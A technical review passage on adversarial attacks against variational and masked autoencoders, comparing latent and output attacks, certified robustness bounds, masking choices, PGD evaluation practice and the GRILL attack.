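The comparison by Kos and colleagues needs labels, and its attacks didn't all use the same amount of distortion. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) avoided both problems in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*. For each pair of images, they ran the attack at 51 values of $C$ and plotted the distance from the output to the target against the distortion of the input. They measured the distortion as a fraction of the distance from the original image to the target, and scaled the output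 distance so that the reconstruction of the original is at 1 and the reconstruction of the target is at 0.

The score is the area under this curve, and a larger score means a more resistant model. If the curve falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the distortion rises from 0 to 0.4, then stays at 0, the area is 0.2. Latent attacks are also scored on the output, so their scores are comparable with those of output attacks.

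They tested a fully connected VAE, a convolutional VAE and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that paints its picture in steps and can use an attention window to work on one part at a time. The averages over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, multiplied by 100, were:

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
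| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |
| All models | 46 | 33 |

The latent attack was slightly stronger on four of the models, and the output attack looks stronger in the bottom row only because of the others, which use 16 steps. Which attack is stronger also depends on the data. For the two non-recurrent VAEs, the output attack did better on faces (27 against 31, and 24 against 28), which agrees with what Kos and colleagues saw.

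Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues credited both recurrence and attention with making DRAW more resistant, but their figures support the claim less well for recurrence. Without attention, going from 1 step to 16 raised the score under the latent attack from 19 to 75. The score under the output attack stayed at 26 or 27, about the same as the plain VAE's, so most of the apparent gain in robustness came from the latent attack failing. With attention, the same increase in steps raised the score under the output attack from 37 to 47.

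The latent attack may fail on DRAW because the encoder gets feedback about the picture painted so far. Each code therefore corrects a particular unfinished picture, so matching some of the 16 codes doesn't necessarily bring the final picture closer to the target.

Even the best attacks had limits. None of them reproduced the target well without distorting the input in ways that people would notice immediately.

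### The maximum-damage attack

An untargeted attacker wants to move the reconstruction as far as possible. Kos and colleagues tried moving the latent code as far as possible instead, and usually found no reasonable adversarial example. They penalised the size of the perturbation but didn't cap it. Because the distance between two codes has no upper limit, the search could always go further. A fixed limit on the perturbation's size removes this problem.

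Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, introduced the maximum-damage attack on the output. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the encoder's mean and standard deviation, $\xi$ for the random noise and $\psi$ for the decoder, it solves

$$\max_\delta\; \left\|\psi\big(\mu(x+\delta) + \xi \odot \sigma(x+\delta)\big) - \psi\big(\mu(x)\big)\right\|_2$$

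with a cap on the size of $\delta$. The text gives the original image as the reference, but the formula uses the clean reconstruction. Since only the attacked side includes noise, the two reconstructions usually differ even at $\delta = 0$, which gives the search a gradient to start from.

An attacker could also do damage just by making the latent code noisier. To see how much this contributes, Camuto and colleagues let the perturbation act through the mean alone, the standard deviation alone, or both, on 25 images for each VAE. Most of the damage came through the mean.

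The term "maximum damage" doesn't always refer to the same attack. In their 2024 study of faces, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used it for their attack on the latent code, expecting the reconstruction error to rise too. A robustness figure for a maximum-damage attack can therefore come from an attack on either the latent code or the output.

### What a certificate guarantees

Since a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, Camuto and colleagues also looked for a size below which no perturbation can do much harm. They call a VAE $r$-robust to a perturbation if the attacked reconstruction is more likely than not to land within a distance $r$ of the clean one. The perturbations that a VAE can withstand in this sense have an $\ell_2$ length of at least roughly

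$$\frac{\min_j \sigma_j \; \Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J_\mu\|_F}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the encoder's noise alone keeps the reconstruction within $r$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. $\|J_\mu\|_F$ measures how steeply the encoder's mean changes with the input. If the smallest $\sigma_j$ is 0.1, $p$ is 0.84 and $\|J_\mu\|_F$ is 0.5, the result is about 0.2.

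A noisier code therefore gives more protection until the noise ruins the reconstructions, at which point $p$ drops below one half and the bound turns negative. The formula assumes that the encoder is linear near the image and that the perturbation changes only the mean, so the bound is approximate rather than guaranteed.

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, removed both approximations by controlling the network's Lipschitz constants during training. A function with Lipschitz constant $a$ never makes the distance between two points more than $a$ times as long. Let the decoder have constant $a$ and the encoder's mean constant $b$, and fix the standard deviations $\sigma$ in advance. Then for every input, and with a probability above $q$, the reconstruction stays within $r$ of the clean one if the perturbation is shorter than

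$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-q)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|_2^2}$$

The probability refers to the VAE's random draws. In the MNIST experiments, $r$ was 8, $q$ was one half and $\|\sigma\|_2$ was typically 0.1. The formula then gives a safe length of 0.22 when both Lipschitz constants are 5, and 0.05 when both are 10. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a distance of 8 is a root-mean-square change of 0.29 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. So the guarantee allows a large change to the picture even when the perturbation is small, and in up to half of the draws the distance may exceed 8.

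The advantage is that the guarantee holds against every attack within the limit, whether it targets the output or the code, and doesn't depend on how well anyone searched. It does have several conditions:

- The encoder's distribution must be Gaussian with independent coordinates.
- The budget must use the $\ell_2$ norm.
- The VAE must draw its code at random when in use, as it does in training.
- The Lipschitz constants must really hold, which Barrett and colleagues ensured by constraining every layer. An ordinary VAE that someone has already trained doesn't come with useful constants.

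The constraint also reduces accuracy. Constants below about 5 harmed reconstruction too much, and constants above about 10 left the VAEs no more robust than ordinary ones. The networks were small and fully connected.

In practice, the perturbations needed to break these VAEs were often much larger than the certified length. One reason is that the bound multiplies the encoder's worst stretch by the decoder's worst stretch, as if both happened in the same direction, though they may not.

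### When a change in the code reaches the picture

That mismatch is also the main weakness of a latent attack. For small perturbations, a latent attack maximises $\|J_\phi\delta\|$ and an output attack maximises $\|J_\psi J_\phi\delta\|$, where $J_\phi$ and $J_\psi$ are the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder. The two attacks have the same solution if the decoder stretches all directions equally, as it does in the earlier projection example.

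Suppose instead that the encoder multiplies the first input number by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, while the decoder multiplies the first code number by 0.1 and the second by 2. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.4. A latent attack uses it all on the first input number, which moves the code by 1.2 but the output by only 0.12. An output attack uses it all on the second, which moves the code by 0.4 and the output by 0.8, more than six times the output change from the latent attack.

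Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, attributed a VAE's vulnerability to the same two factors: how sharply the code responds to the input and how sharply the reconstruction responds to the code. They called the latent attack the most effective known at the time. But they meant targeted attacks, where a complete match between the codes guarantees that the decoder produces the target's reconstruction. An untargeted latent attack has no such guarantee, since it can keep moving the code away from the original in a direction that the decoder ignores. The early results in favour of latent attacks may therefore not carry over to untargeted ones.

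Distances between codes are also a poor way to compare models. If an encoder multiplies its codes by ten and the decoder first divides them by ten, the reconstructions stay the same, but every $\ell_2$ distance between codes is ten times as large.

A hierarchical VAE has more than one code, and if the codes form a chain, the picture may depend directly only on the last one. Willetts and colleagues found that their defence didn't help such models, and they suspect this is because an attacker needs to control only that last code. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attacked all the codes of a hierarchical VAE together.

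An output attack measures the damage that people would see, so it doesn't use its perturbation budget on latent changes that don't affect the decoder's output. But it takes more computation than a latent attack, and its gradient can shrink during backpropagation through the decoder. To counter the shrinking gradient, GRILL, the method of Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, multiplies the output distance by distances measured at intermediate layers.

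The choice depends partly on how the code will be used. If it will go to a classifier, it doesn't matter whether some changes in the code barely affect the decoder's output, which is one reason to use a latent attack, as Xiang and colleagues do in training. If people will look at the reconstructed image, it makes sense to run both attacks with the same budget and keep the one that changes the output more. If the latent attack runs three times as fast, the time saved can be spent on extra starting points.

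### Evidence from the encoders of image generators

Latent diffusion models, a common type of image generator, work on the latent codes of a VAE and use its decoder to turn the finished code into a picture. Some people attack these models to protect their own images, adding small perturbations to the images before publishing them so that nobody can use the models to imitate or edit them.

*CAT* (2025), a method for testing this protection, observes that the perturbations work because they distort the latent code. To counter this, it retrains the autoencoder to reconstruct each protected image $x_a$ by lowering $\|\psi(\phi(x_a)) - x_a\|^2$. This finding supports targeting the latent code, but it doesn't show that an output attack with the same budget would protect images less well.

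In the small VAEs of Camuto and colleagues, changes to the code's standard deviation did much less damage than changes to its mean. This may not hold for large image generators, since *VOID* (2026) describes a protection that inflates the code's variance. The paper also shows how difficult it can be to work from the final picture. It simulates an opponent who retrains the encoder, decoder and diffusion network together, passing the pixel error back through 15 denoising steps. This took about 79 GB of memory, and unstable gradients stalled the optimisation for over 70 steps. Pulling the codes back towards a standard normal distribution made the retraining converge faster, but the edited images were still badly blurred. An attack on the final picture would adjust pixels instead of weights, but it would need to send its gradient back along the same path.

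Attacking the output also takes more computation because of the loss used to train these autoencoders. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025), which applies adversarial training to them, gives a reconstruction loss that adds a perceptual distance to the pixel error. An attacker who raises that loss has to run the network that computes the perceptual distance at every step, in addition to the encoder and decoder.

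Direct comparisons of latent and output attacks on these encoders, with equal budgets and the same measure of damage, are hard to find. The closest parallel comes from models that answer questions about images, where a language model replaces the decoder. *VEAttack* (2025) attacks only the image encoder, and took about an eighth as long as an attack that used the whole model. Increasing the perturbation budget beyond 8/255 added little damage. The paper hypothesizes that the encoder's output differs from the features that the language model eventually receives, so a larger change in that output doesn't necessarily produce a larger change in those features.

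## Choosing which patches to perturb when parts of the image are masked

During pre-training, a masked autoencoder's encoder usually receives only a quarter of the image, so an attacker has to choose which patches to perturb. In MIMIR, their method for training robust encoders, Xu and colleagues perturb only the visible patches. Huang, Dong and colleagues do the same in one of their baselines in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*. Both groups explain that they do this because the encoder processes only visible patches.

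### Why hidden pixels have no gradient

Write $x_V$ for the visible part of the image and $x_H$ for the hidden part, and split the perturbation into $\delta_V$ and $\delta_H$ in the same way. If the target is the clean image, the loss on the hidden patches is

$$L = \|Y_H(x_V + \delta_V) - x_H\|_2^2$$

where $Y_H$ is the decoder's prediction for those patches. The formula doesn't contain $\delta_H$, so the gradient at every hidden pixel is zero, and PGD never moves those pixels. Letting the search change the whole image therefore gives the same attack as restricting it to the visible patches.

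Xiang and colleagues apply random starting noise to the whole image before masking it, and no later step removes the noise from the hidden patches. This noise is harmless under that mask because the encoder never receives it. But if the perturbed image became the reconstruction target, the decoder would have to predict random noise that can't be inferred from the visible patches. Xiang and colleagues introduce adversarial examples as "the new reconstruction targets", but their equations use the clean image as the target.

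Xu and colleagues also leave the mask tokens alone, on the grounds that only visible patches affect the autoencoder's output. But the mask tokens enter the decoder, so they affect the output too. A better reason to leave them alone is that they are part of the model's learned weights, so changing them would alter the model rather than the input.

### Encoders that drop patches and encoders that receive mask tokens

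An MAE encoder receives only the visible patches. *SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the full list of positions by replacing each hidden patch with a mask token before the encoder runs. The hidden pixels still don't reach the encoder, so their gradient is zero and the visible-patch rule holds. Xiang and colleagues write that SimMIM reconstructs from all patches, which can only mean all patch positions, including those holding mask tokens.

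With 49 visible patches, an MAE encoder outputs 49 patch codes, and the decoder predicts the hidden patches from them. A SimMIM encoder outputs a code for every position, and a single linear layer turns those codes into pixels. A latent attack on SimMIM can therefore disturb the encoder's inferences about the hidden patches, while on an MAE it can disturb only the codes of the visible ones. Latent and reconstruction attacks should also be more alike on SimMIM, though some changes in the code can still leave the pixels unchanged.

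A complete grid also suits networks that can't skip patches. According to *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022), SimMIM works directly with vision transformers, Swin transformers and convolutional networks. MIMIR follows the MAE design, so Xu and colleagues had to adapt it for Swin and convolutional networks. For Swin, which processes an image in local windows, they grouped the visible patches within each window. For convolutional networks, they used sparse convolution, which can handle an image with irregular gaps.

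An ordinary convolution combines each pixel with its neighbours, so at the edge of a visible patch it would also use hidden pixels. The same could happen in a vision transformer with a convolutional block in front, a design Xu and colleagues also tested. If that block combines pixels across patch borders before masking, some hidden pixels have a gradient. A quick test is to change the hidden pixels and see whether the encoder's output changes.

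The order of masking and perturbing can also matter. In their survey, Qi and Shah write the masked image as $x \odot m$, where $m$ is 1 on visible pixels and 0 on hidden ones, and then add the perturbation to give $x \odot m + \delta$. The order makes no difference for an MAE encoder, which drops the hidden patches. But if a network receives the blanked-out image, this formula lets the attacker draw a faint pattern in the blank squares, which someone who alters the picture before masking couldn't do. Writing $(x + \delta) \odot m$ instead prevents this.

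### Where the perturbation sits and where the loss is counted

The perturbation and the loss can cover different parts of the image. In the original MAE, the loss covers only hidden patches, so perturbing visible patches increases the loss only by changing the predictions for the hidden ones.

Suppose an image has three values, 1, 2 and 1.8, and the third is hidden. The model predicts the hidden value as the mean of the visible ones, which is 1.5, so the squared error is 0.09. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.1. The gradient of the error at each visible value is $2(1.5 - 1.8) \times 0.5 = -0.3$, so the attacker lowers both. The visible values become 0.9 and 1.9, the prediction falls to 1.4, and the error rises to 0.16. Changing the hidden value has no effect, because the model doesn't see it and the target is still the original 1.8.

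Under a moving reference, the attacker could instead raise the hidden value to 1.9. The error is again 0.16, but the encoder still receives the same 1 and 2 as before. If the search may change all three values, it combines the two changes and the error reaches 0.25. With an $\ell_2$ budget, it would put two thirds of the squared length on the hidden value, which the encoder never receives. So with this reference, the visible-patch rule restricts the search, and the programmer has to enforce it.

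The rule removes the shortcut only if the loss leaves out the visible patches. Suppose the model also outputs 1.5 in the two visible places, and the loss adds up the errors in all three, starting at 0.59. With a clean target, the best attack again lowers both visible values, which raises the total to 0.68. With a moving reference, the best attack on the visible values lowers 1 to 0.9 and raises 2 to 2.1. This raises the total to 0.81, even though the prediction is still 1.5 everywhere.

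### A loss on hidden patches or on the whole image

In ordinary training, a loss on only the hidden patches works better than a loss on the whole image. When He and colleagues counted the error on all pixels, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, and they say they chose the hidden-patch loss purely because of its results. Xie and colleagues found a larger gap, with 82.8% accuracy for the hidden-patch loss and 81.7% for the whole-image loss. They suspect that the network wastes capacity on copying the visible patches.

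An attacker has a different reason to leave out the visible patches. If training never counted the error there, the model's output on them is poor. He et al. note that it looks worse than the output on hidden patches, and Xie et al. found a severe checkerboard pattern. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.04 on the 147 hidden patches and 0.20 on the 49 visible ones. The average over the whole image is 0.08, and the visible patches contribute more than 60% of it. An attack that raises this average could do so largely by worsening output that was already meaningless.

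Pixel scaling also affects which patches an attack favours. He et al. trained a version that predicts normalised pixels, subtracting each hidden patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 84.9% to 85.4%. An attack on the normalised loss gives a patch of plain sky as much weight as a patch of fur, while an attack on raw pixels tends to favour patches with strong contrast. Normalising also makes the moving reference worse, because a perturbation of 0.03 per pixel can largely replace the normalised pattern of a hidden patch whose standard deviation is 0.01.

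The three adversarial pre-training methods define their losses as follows:

| Method | Where the perturbation sits | What the attack raises | What training lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (MIMIR) | Visible patches | Pixel error, without saying on which patches | Pixel error against the clean image, also without saying |
| Huang and colleagues | Visible patches | Pixel error multiplied by the mask | Pixel error against the clean image, with no mask in the formula |
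| Xiang and colleagues (AEMIM) | Whole image, masked afterwards | Distance between encoder features | The usual MAE loss against the clean image |

MIMIR most likely measures reconstruction error on the hidden patches only. Xu and colleagues write that the decoder reconstructs these patches and that they measure the error as the original MAE does, but their formulas compare the complete output with the complete image.

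The formula of Huang and colleagues makes sense if their mask is 1 on hidden patches, the ones an MAE learns to predict. They may have left the mask out of the training formula as shorthand, since the MAE loss already ignores visible patches. Their attack formula applies the mask only to the loss. The perturbation doesn't need a mask, because the gradient at the hidden pixels is zero.

On an MAE, the attack of Xiang and colleagues compares the codes of the visible patches before and after the perturbation. It uses no pixel error, so there is no need to choose which patches to measure one on. Training then lowers an error on the hidden patches, so the attack and training measure different quantities on different parts of the image.

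### How much of the image the attacker can change

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, split into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels with 768 values each. When 49 patches are visible, the attacker can usefully change 37,632 values.

If the attacker may change each of $n$ numbers by up to $\varepsilon$, the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Perturbing only a quarter of the numbers therefore halves this limit. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the limit is about 3.0 on the visible patches, compared with 6.1 on the whole image. SimMIM hides 60% of the image by default, so the limit on its visible patches is about 63% of the full-image limit.

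The encoder receives only a quarter of the image, and every patch it receives carries the full $\varepsilon$ per pixel, so halving the perturbation's length doesn't halve its effective strength for the encoder. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker can instead concentrate the same total length on a quarter of the pixels, which doubles the typical change per pixel.

Comparing budgets between pre-training and testing therefore takes care. For ImageNet, Xu and colleagues pre-trained with a budget of 8/255 and tested the finished classifier at 4/255. The maximum $\ell_2$ length is the same in both cases, about 6.1, because the pre-training attack covers a quarter of the image at twice the strength. The researchers don't give this as their reason for choosing these budgets, and they used 8/255 for both pre-training and testing on two datasets of smaller images.

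### When the mask changes

MAE training draws a new random mask each time it uses an image. If the attack and the training update use the same mask, the attack perturbs every visible patch the encoder trains on. Huang and colleagues generate the masks once for each batch of images, before the attack begins. MIMIR's step-by-step listing doesn't show when the program draws the mask.

This is easy to get wrong. If the code draws a new random mask inside each model call, the attack and the update use different masks. Each of the 49 perturbed patches then has a one in four chance of being visible during the update, so the encoder receives on average 12.25 perturbed patches and about 37 clean ones. This makes the training much less adversarial than the stated budget suggests.

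Drawing a new mask at every step of the search also weakens the attack because each step changes only the patches visible at the time. For example, an attack might start from the clean image and take ten steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Even if a pixel's gradient always has the same sign, its patch must be visible at least four times for the pixel to reach the limit. That happens for about 22% of patches. With a fixed mask, all the visible patches could reach the limit after four steps.

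An attacker who wants one perturbation that works for many masks can average the gradient over $K$ masks at each step. This updates every patch visible under at least one of the masks. The share of patches never visible is $0.75^K$, which is 5.6% for ten masks, or about 11 of the 196 patches. Later steps use new masks, so those patches are soon updated too. With a sign-based step, a patch visible under only one of the ten masks still changes by the full step size.

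The attacker can cover the image more efficiently than with independent random masks by shuffling the patches, dividing them into four groups of 49, and making each group visible in turn. This covers every patch exactly once, whereas four independent masks leave about 32% of the patches unseen. Each mask is still random on its own, and the encoder processes 196 patches in total, as many as in one pass over the whole image.

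A shared perturbation is generally weaker than one made for a particular mask, because different masks can call for opposite changes to the same pixel. The three-value image shows this. The model always predicts the hidden value as the mean of the other two, and the attacker may again change each value by 0.1:

| Hidden value | Error before the attack | Best attack for this mask | Best shared attack |
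|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The shared attack lowers patch 1 and raises the other two. It does damage only when patch 1 is hidden, because under the other masks the two visible changes cancel out. Fixing one mask and attacking it is therefore better for making training examples. The shared attack is better when the masks that will be applied to the perturbed image are unknown, and the attacker should score it on masks that the search didn't use.

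### The finished encoder receives the whole image

Keeping mask tokens out of the encoder removes one difference between pre-training and later use, but the number of patches still changes. The encoder processes only the 49 visible patches during pre-training, but all 196 patches of the complete image in the finished classifier. Each patch can then exchange information with 195 others instead of 48, and an attacker can perturb all 196 patches together instead of 49.

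The purpose of the perturbation also changes. During pre-training, the attacker perturbs the image to worsen the prediction of missing patches, but the finished classifier has no missing patches to predict. It isn't obvious whether this makes the classifier more or less robust. A complete image gives the encoder more context for recognising a damaged patch, but the attacker has damaged that context too.

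The MAE's reconstruction error does not test the finished encoder when the mask ratio is zero. No patches are hidden, so a loss on hidden patches has no terms, and a loss on the whole image measures only the outputs that MAE training ignored. A lower mask ratio, such as 10%, lets the attacker perturb most of the image and still leaves some patches to predict, but the decoder learned to reconstruct images from far fewer visible patches.

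A latent attack, like the one Xu and colleagues run on their fine-tuned models, avoids this problem because the encoder can encode a complete image without a mask or decoder. Fine-tuning can also narrow the gap. Xu and colleagues fine-tune with adversarial training on complete images, a step they consider necessary for a robust classifier.

### Choosing the mask instead of the pixels

An adversary can also leave the pixels unchanged and choose which ones to hide. In the three-value image, hiding the value 1.8 gives an error of 0.09, and changing the visible values raises the error to at most 0.16. Hiding the value 1 instead gives an error of 0.81 without changing any value.

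For a real image, there are more than $10^{46}$ ways to leave 49 of 196 patches visible, so nobody can try them all. Qi and Shah describe a method called ADIOS, which trains a second network to produce the mask. If $\mathcal{M}$ is that network, with weights $\varphi$, and $\theta$ stands for the autoencoder's weights, the two train against each other:

$$\min_\theta \max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(Y(x \odot \mathcal{M}(x)),\, x\big)$$

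Here $D$ is a distance, which can compare pixels or encoder features. The mask has values between 0 and 1, which lets the gradient pass through it. The formula doesn't limit how much the mask may hide, so the mask could make reconstruction impossible by hiding the whole image. ADIOS therefore adds a penalty for masks that hide everything or nothing. Requiring a fixed number of hidden patches would also rule out these masks.

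Qi and Shah call the mask a multiplicative adversary and the ordinary perturbation an additive one. If the encoder receives $(x + \delta) \odot m$ and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at that input, the gradients for the two adversaries are

$$\nabla_\delta L = m \odot g, \qquad \nabla_m L = (x + \delta) \odot g$$

The visible-patch rule is the special case of the first formula in which $m$ is 0 or 1. A mask value of 0.1 only dims a pixel, so an additive attacker can still perturb it, with a tenth of the usual gradient. Under the second formula, the mask can't change a pixel whose value is zero, while an additive attacker can brighten it.

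The two adversaries also have different limits. A mask adversary can remove an object completely, which an additive attacker can't do by slightly changing every visible pixel, but it can't add a misleading pattern. An encoder that copes with missing patches therefore doesn't necessarily resist small perturbations, and a mask adversary's success doesn't show how much damage a perturbation within a budget of $\varepsilon$ can do.

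A third option is to perturb the information about where each patch belongs. In adversarial positional embeddings, another method that Qi and Shah describe, PGD shifts the coordinates that the network uses for the patches. The pixels and the mask stay the same, but the network can no longer rely on nearby patches to fill a gap. Like a change to the mask tokens, this alters the model's internal values, so it is useful in training, but an outsider couldn't do it by editing a picture.

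The mask that raises the error most may not be the best one for training. Xie and colleagues measured the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one. Accuracy after fine-tuning was highest when this distance was about 10 to 20 pixels, and lower when the gaps were easier or harder to fill. When a mask covered an object completely, their model filled the space with background texture, since nothing visible showed that the object was there.

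He and colleagues also found that random masks worked best. With 75% of patches masked, accuracy after fine-tuning was 84.9% for random masks, 82.8% for masks that hid large blocks, and 84.0% for masks that kept one patch in every group of four, which leaves no hidden patch far from a visible one. Xu and colleagues use random masks for a similar reason. They argue that hiding the foreground makes the task harder and the features better, but that hiding all of it leaves the model with too little information.

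## Running the attack and finding out whether it failed

With the reference, layer and mask rule chosen, the attack itself is a PGD search with a few additions. For one image and an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, the full procedure is:

1. Write the chosen comparison as a single number to raise, $f(x+\delta)$, and keep the model's weights fixed.
2. Draw every value of $\delta$ at random between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. This also avoids the zero gradient that some references have at the clean image.
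3. Compute the gradient of $f$ with respect to the pixels. If the code is random, average the gradient over several draws. If the perturbation has to work under many masks, average over masks too.
4. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Return every value of $\delta$ to the budget, then clip $x+\delta$ to the valid range of brightness.
6. Measure the damage and save $\delta$ if the damage is the highest so far. Repeat from step 3 until the damage stops rising.
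7. Start again from new random points, and keep the most damaging perturbation for each image.

With an $\ell_2$ budget, step 4 follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length $\alpha$, and step 5 shortens $\delta$ if it exceeds the budget. The brightness clip can't break either budget, because it only moves pixels back towards their original values.

Step 6 is easy to miss. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last point of the search, even when an earlier point had fooled the classifier and the last one hadn't. An autoencoder attack can lose its best result in the same way, because a large step can overshoot and reduce the damage.

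The choice in step 7 has to be made separately for each image. Suppose one run causes damage of 5 to image A and 2 to image B, and another run causes 1 and 6. Each run averages 3.5, but taking the worst result for each image gives an average of 5.5.

### Averaging over a random code

A VAE's random draw makes each gradient noisy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, deal with randomness in classifiers by averaging the gradient over many draws at every step, which estimates the gradient of the average loss. If the noise in one pixel's gradient is five times as large as the gradient itself, a single draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time, the average of ten draws 74%, and the average of a hundred 98%.

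Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues instead handled the randomness by running 128 attacks for each setting and averaging the resulting distortions. This makes the measurement steadier but doesn't improve the gradient used in any single search.

Pintor and colleagues test for unreliable gradients by computing the loss at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 from the image. If the loss changes by 10% or more on average, they recommend averaging. The starting loss can be zero when the reference is the clean reconstruction, so for an autoencoder attack the test needs to use an image that is already perturbed.

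Randomness also affects which perturbation the attacker chooses. The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the attacker should measure the chosen perturbation again with new random draws before reporting its damage.

### Step size and number of steps

A pixel that starts at one edge of the budget has to travel $2\varepsilon$ to reach the other edge, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least $2\varepsilon$. Ten steps of size 2 are enough for a budget of 8. Xu and colleagues use a step of 10 with the same budget for their one-step attack in pre-training. If the starting values are uniform over the budget, 62.5% of the pixels reach the edge they are moved toward, and the rest end between 2 and 8 on that side.

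The number of steps in an attack is hard to interpret without the step size. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that divides each pixel's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so each step moves a pixel by roughly the learning rate. On an autoencoder with a diffusion decoder, their learning rate is 0.0001 and their smallest budget is 0.21, so a pixel needs about 2,100 steps to reach the limit. On the masked autoencoder, the learning rate is 0.01 and the smallest budget is 0.05, so a pixel needs about five steps.

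Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge. The simplest way to choose the number is to add steps until the result stops changing. For example, *MemLoss* (2025), which presents a method for adversarially training classifiers, reports robust accuracy of 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200, and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000. By contrast, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the count from 10 to 500 and found that two of the classifiers it tested lost accuracy sharply, so a ten-step test would have overstated their robustness.

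Pintor and colleagues turn this into a rule based on the best loss so far. If the last ten steps contribute 1% or more of the total improvement, the search hasn't converged. For example, if the damage rises from 0.01 to 0.07 and the last ten steps account for 0.003 of that rise, they contribute 5%, so the search should continue.

### One perturbation per image or one for all

A universal attack uses a single perturbation to damage many images. It can't do more average damage than the best separate perturbations under the same budget, because the shared perturbation is also an option for each image. A model that withstands a universal attack may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks on single images.

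Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues get their main results from universal attacks. For single-image attacks on autoencoders, they show example reconstructions but no averages. Their printed algorithm takes the test set as input, so the scores may not show how well the perturbation works on new images. The algorithm also leaves out the brightness clip, which matters to anyone reusing it on ordinary pictures.

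### Why a weak attack makes a model look robust

The damage from any perturbation the search finds is a lower bound on the worst-case damage. A poor search finds less damage, but the model is just as vulnerable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about gradient masking, where a model's gradients are of little use to an attacker. Masking can make a gradient-based attack fail without removing any of the harmful perturbations.

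This is a common problem in research on classifiers. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They describe three causes, all of which can occur in an autoencoder:

- An operation has no useful derivative. Some autoencoders round each code to the nearest entry in a fixed list, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.
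- The gradient depends on a random draw, as in a VAE.
- The gradient shrinks or grows out of control in a very deep computation, such as a decoder that runs many denoising steps.

When an operation has no useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues run the real operation forwards but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) used this technique on four autoencoders with rounded codes in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*. They had fine-tuned the encoders to resist a label-free attack, and under that attack a classifier could still make diagnoses from the reconstructions with a mean AUC of 0.800 to 0.915 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Under the new attack, the AUC fell to about zero for three of the four. But the new attack also used the classifier's loss, so the drop doesn't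 show how much of the apparent robustness came from masked gradients.

### The GRILL attack

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, who introduced GRILL in 2025, attribute the shrinking gradients in autoencoders to the layers' weight matrices. A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. The researchers call a layer ill-conditioned if its largest singular value is far greater than its smallest. The gradient passes back through the same matrices, so a singular value of 0.001 makes the matching component of the gradient a thousand times smaller. They argue that after several such layers, too little of the gradient is left to guide the search.

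GRILL measures how far the perturbation moves each intermediate layer, $\delta_k$, and how far it moves the final output, $\delta^*$. The attack then raises

$$L = \delta^* \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \delta_k$$

where $n$ is the number of layers. By the product rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = \Big(\sum_k \delta_k\Big)\nabla\delta^* \;+\; \delta^* \sum_k \nabla\delta_k$$

Suppose the output has moved by 0.5, but its gradient has vanished on the way back through the decoder. The first term is then zero, while the second is half the sum of the layer gradients. Early layers have only a short path back to the pixels, so their gradients can still give the search a direction.

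In a universal attack, GRILL adds up the distances over a batch of images before multiplying the totals. An image with a large output change and another with large changes in its hidden layers can therefore produce a high loss together, even if neither would alone.

### What GRILL gained

The experiments cover five autoencoders and measure each attack by the $\ell_2$ change in the output, using 2,000 samples for each combination of attack and distance. The $\beta$-VAE is a VAE with a heavier penalty on its code, and the TC-VAE penalises dependence between code coordinates. NVAE is a hierarchical VAE, and DiffAE uses a diffusion model as its decoder.

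| Model | Ill-conditioning | Ordinary attacks tested | GRILL's gain over the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$-VAE | Mild | Output and latent | About none |
| TC-VAE | Mild | Output and latent | Up to 12.66% |
| Masked autoencoder | Mild | Output and latent | None on average |
| DiffAE | Severe in the last encoder layer | Latent only | 13.89% to 16.31% |
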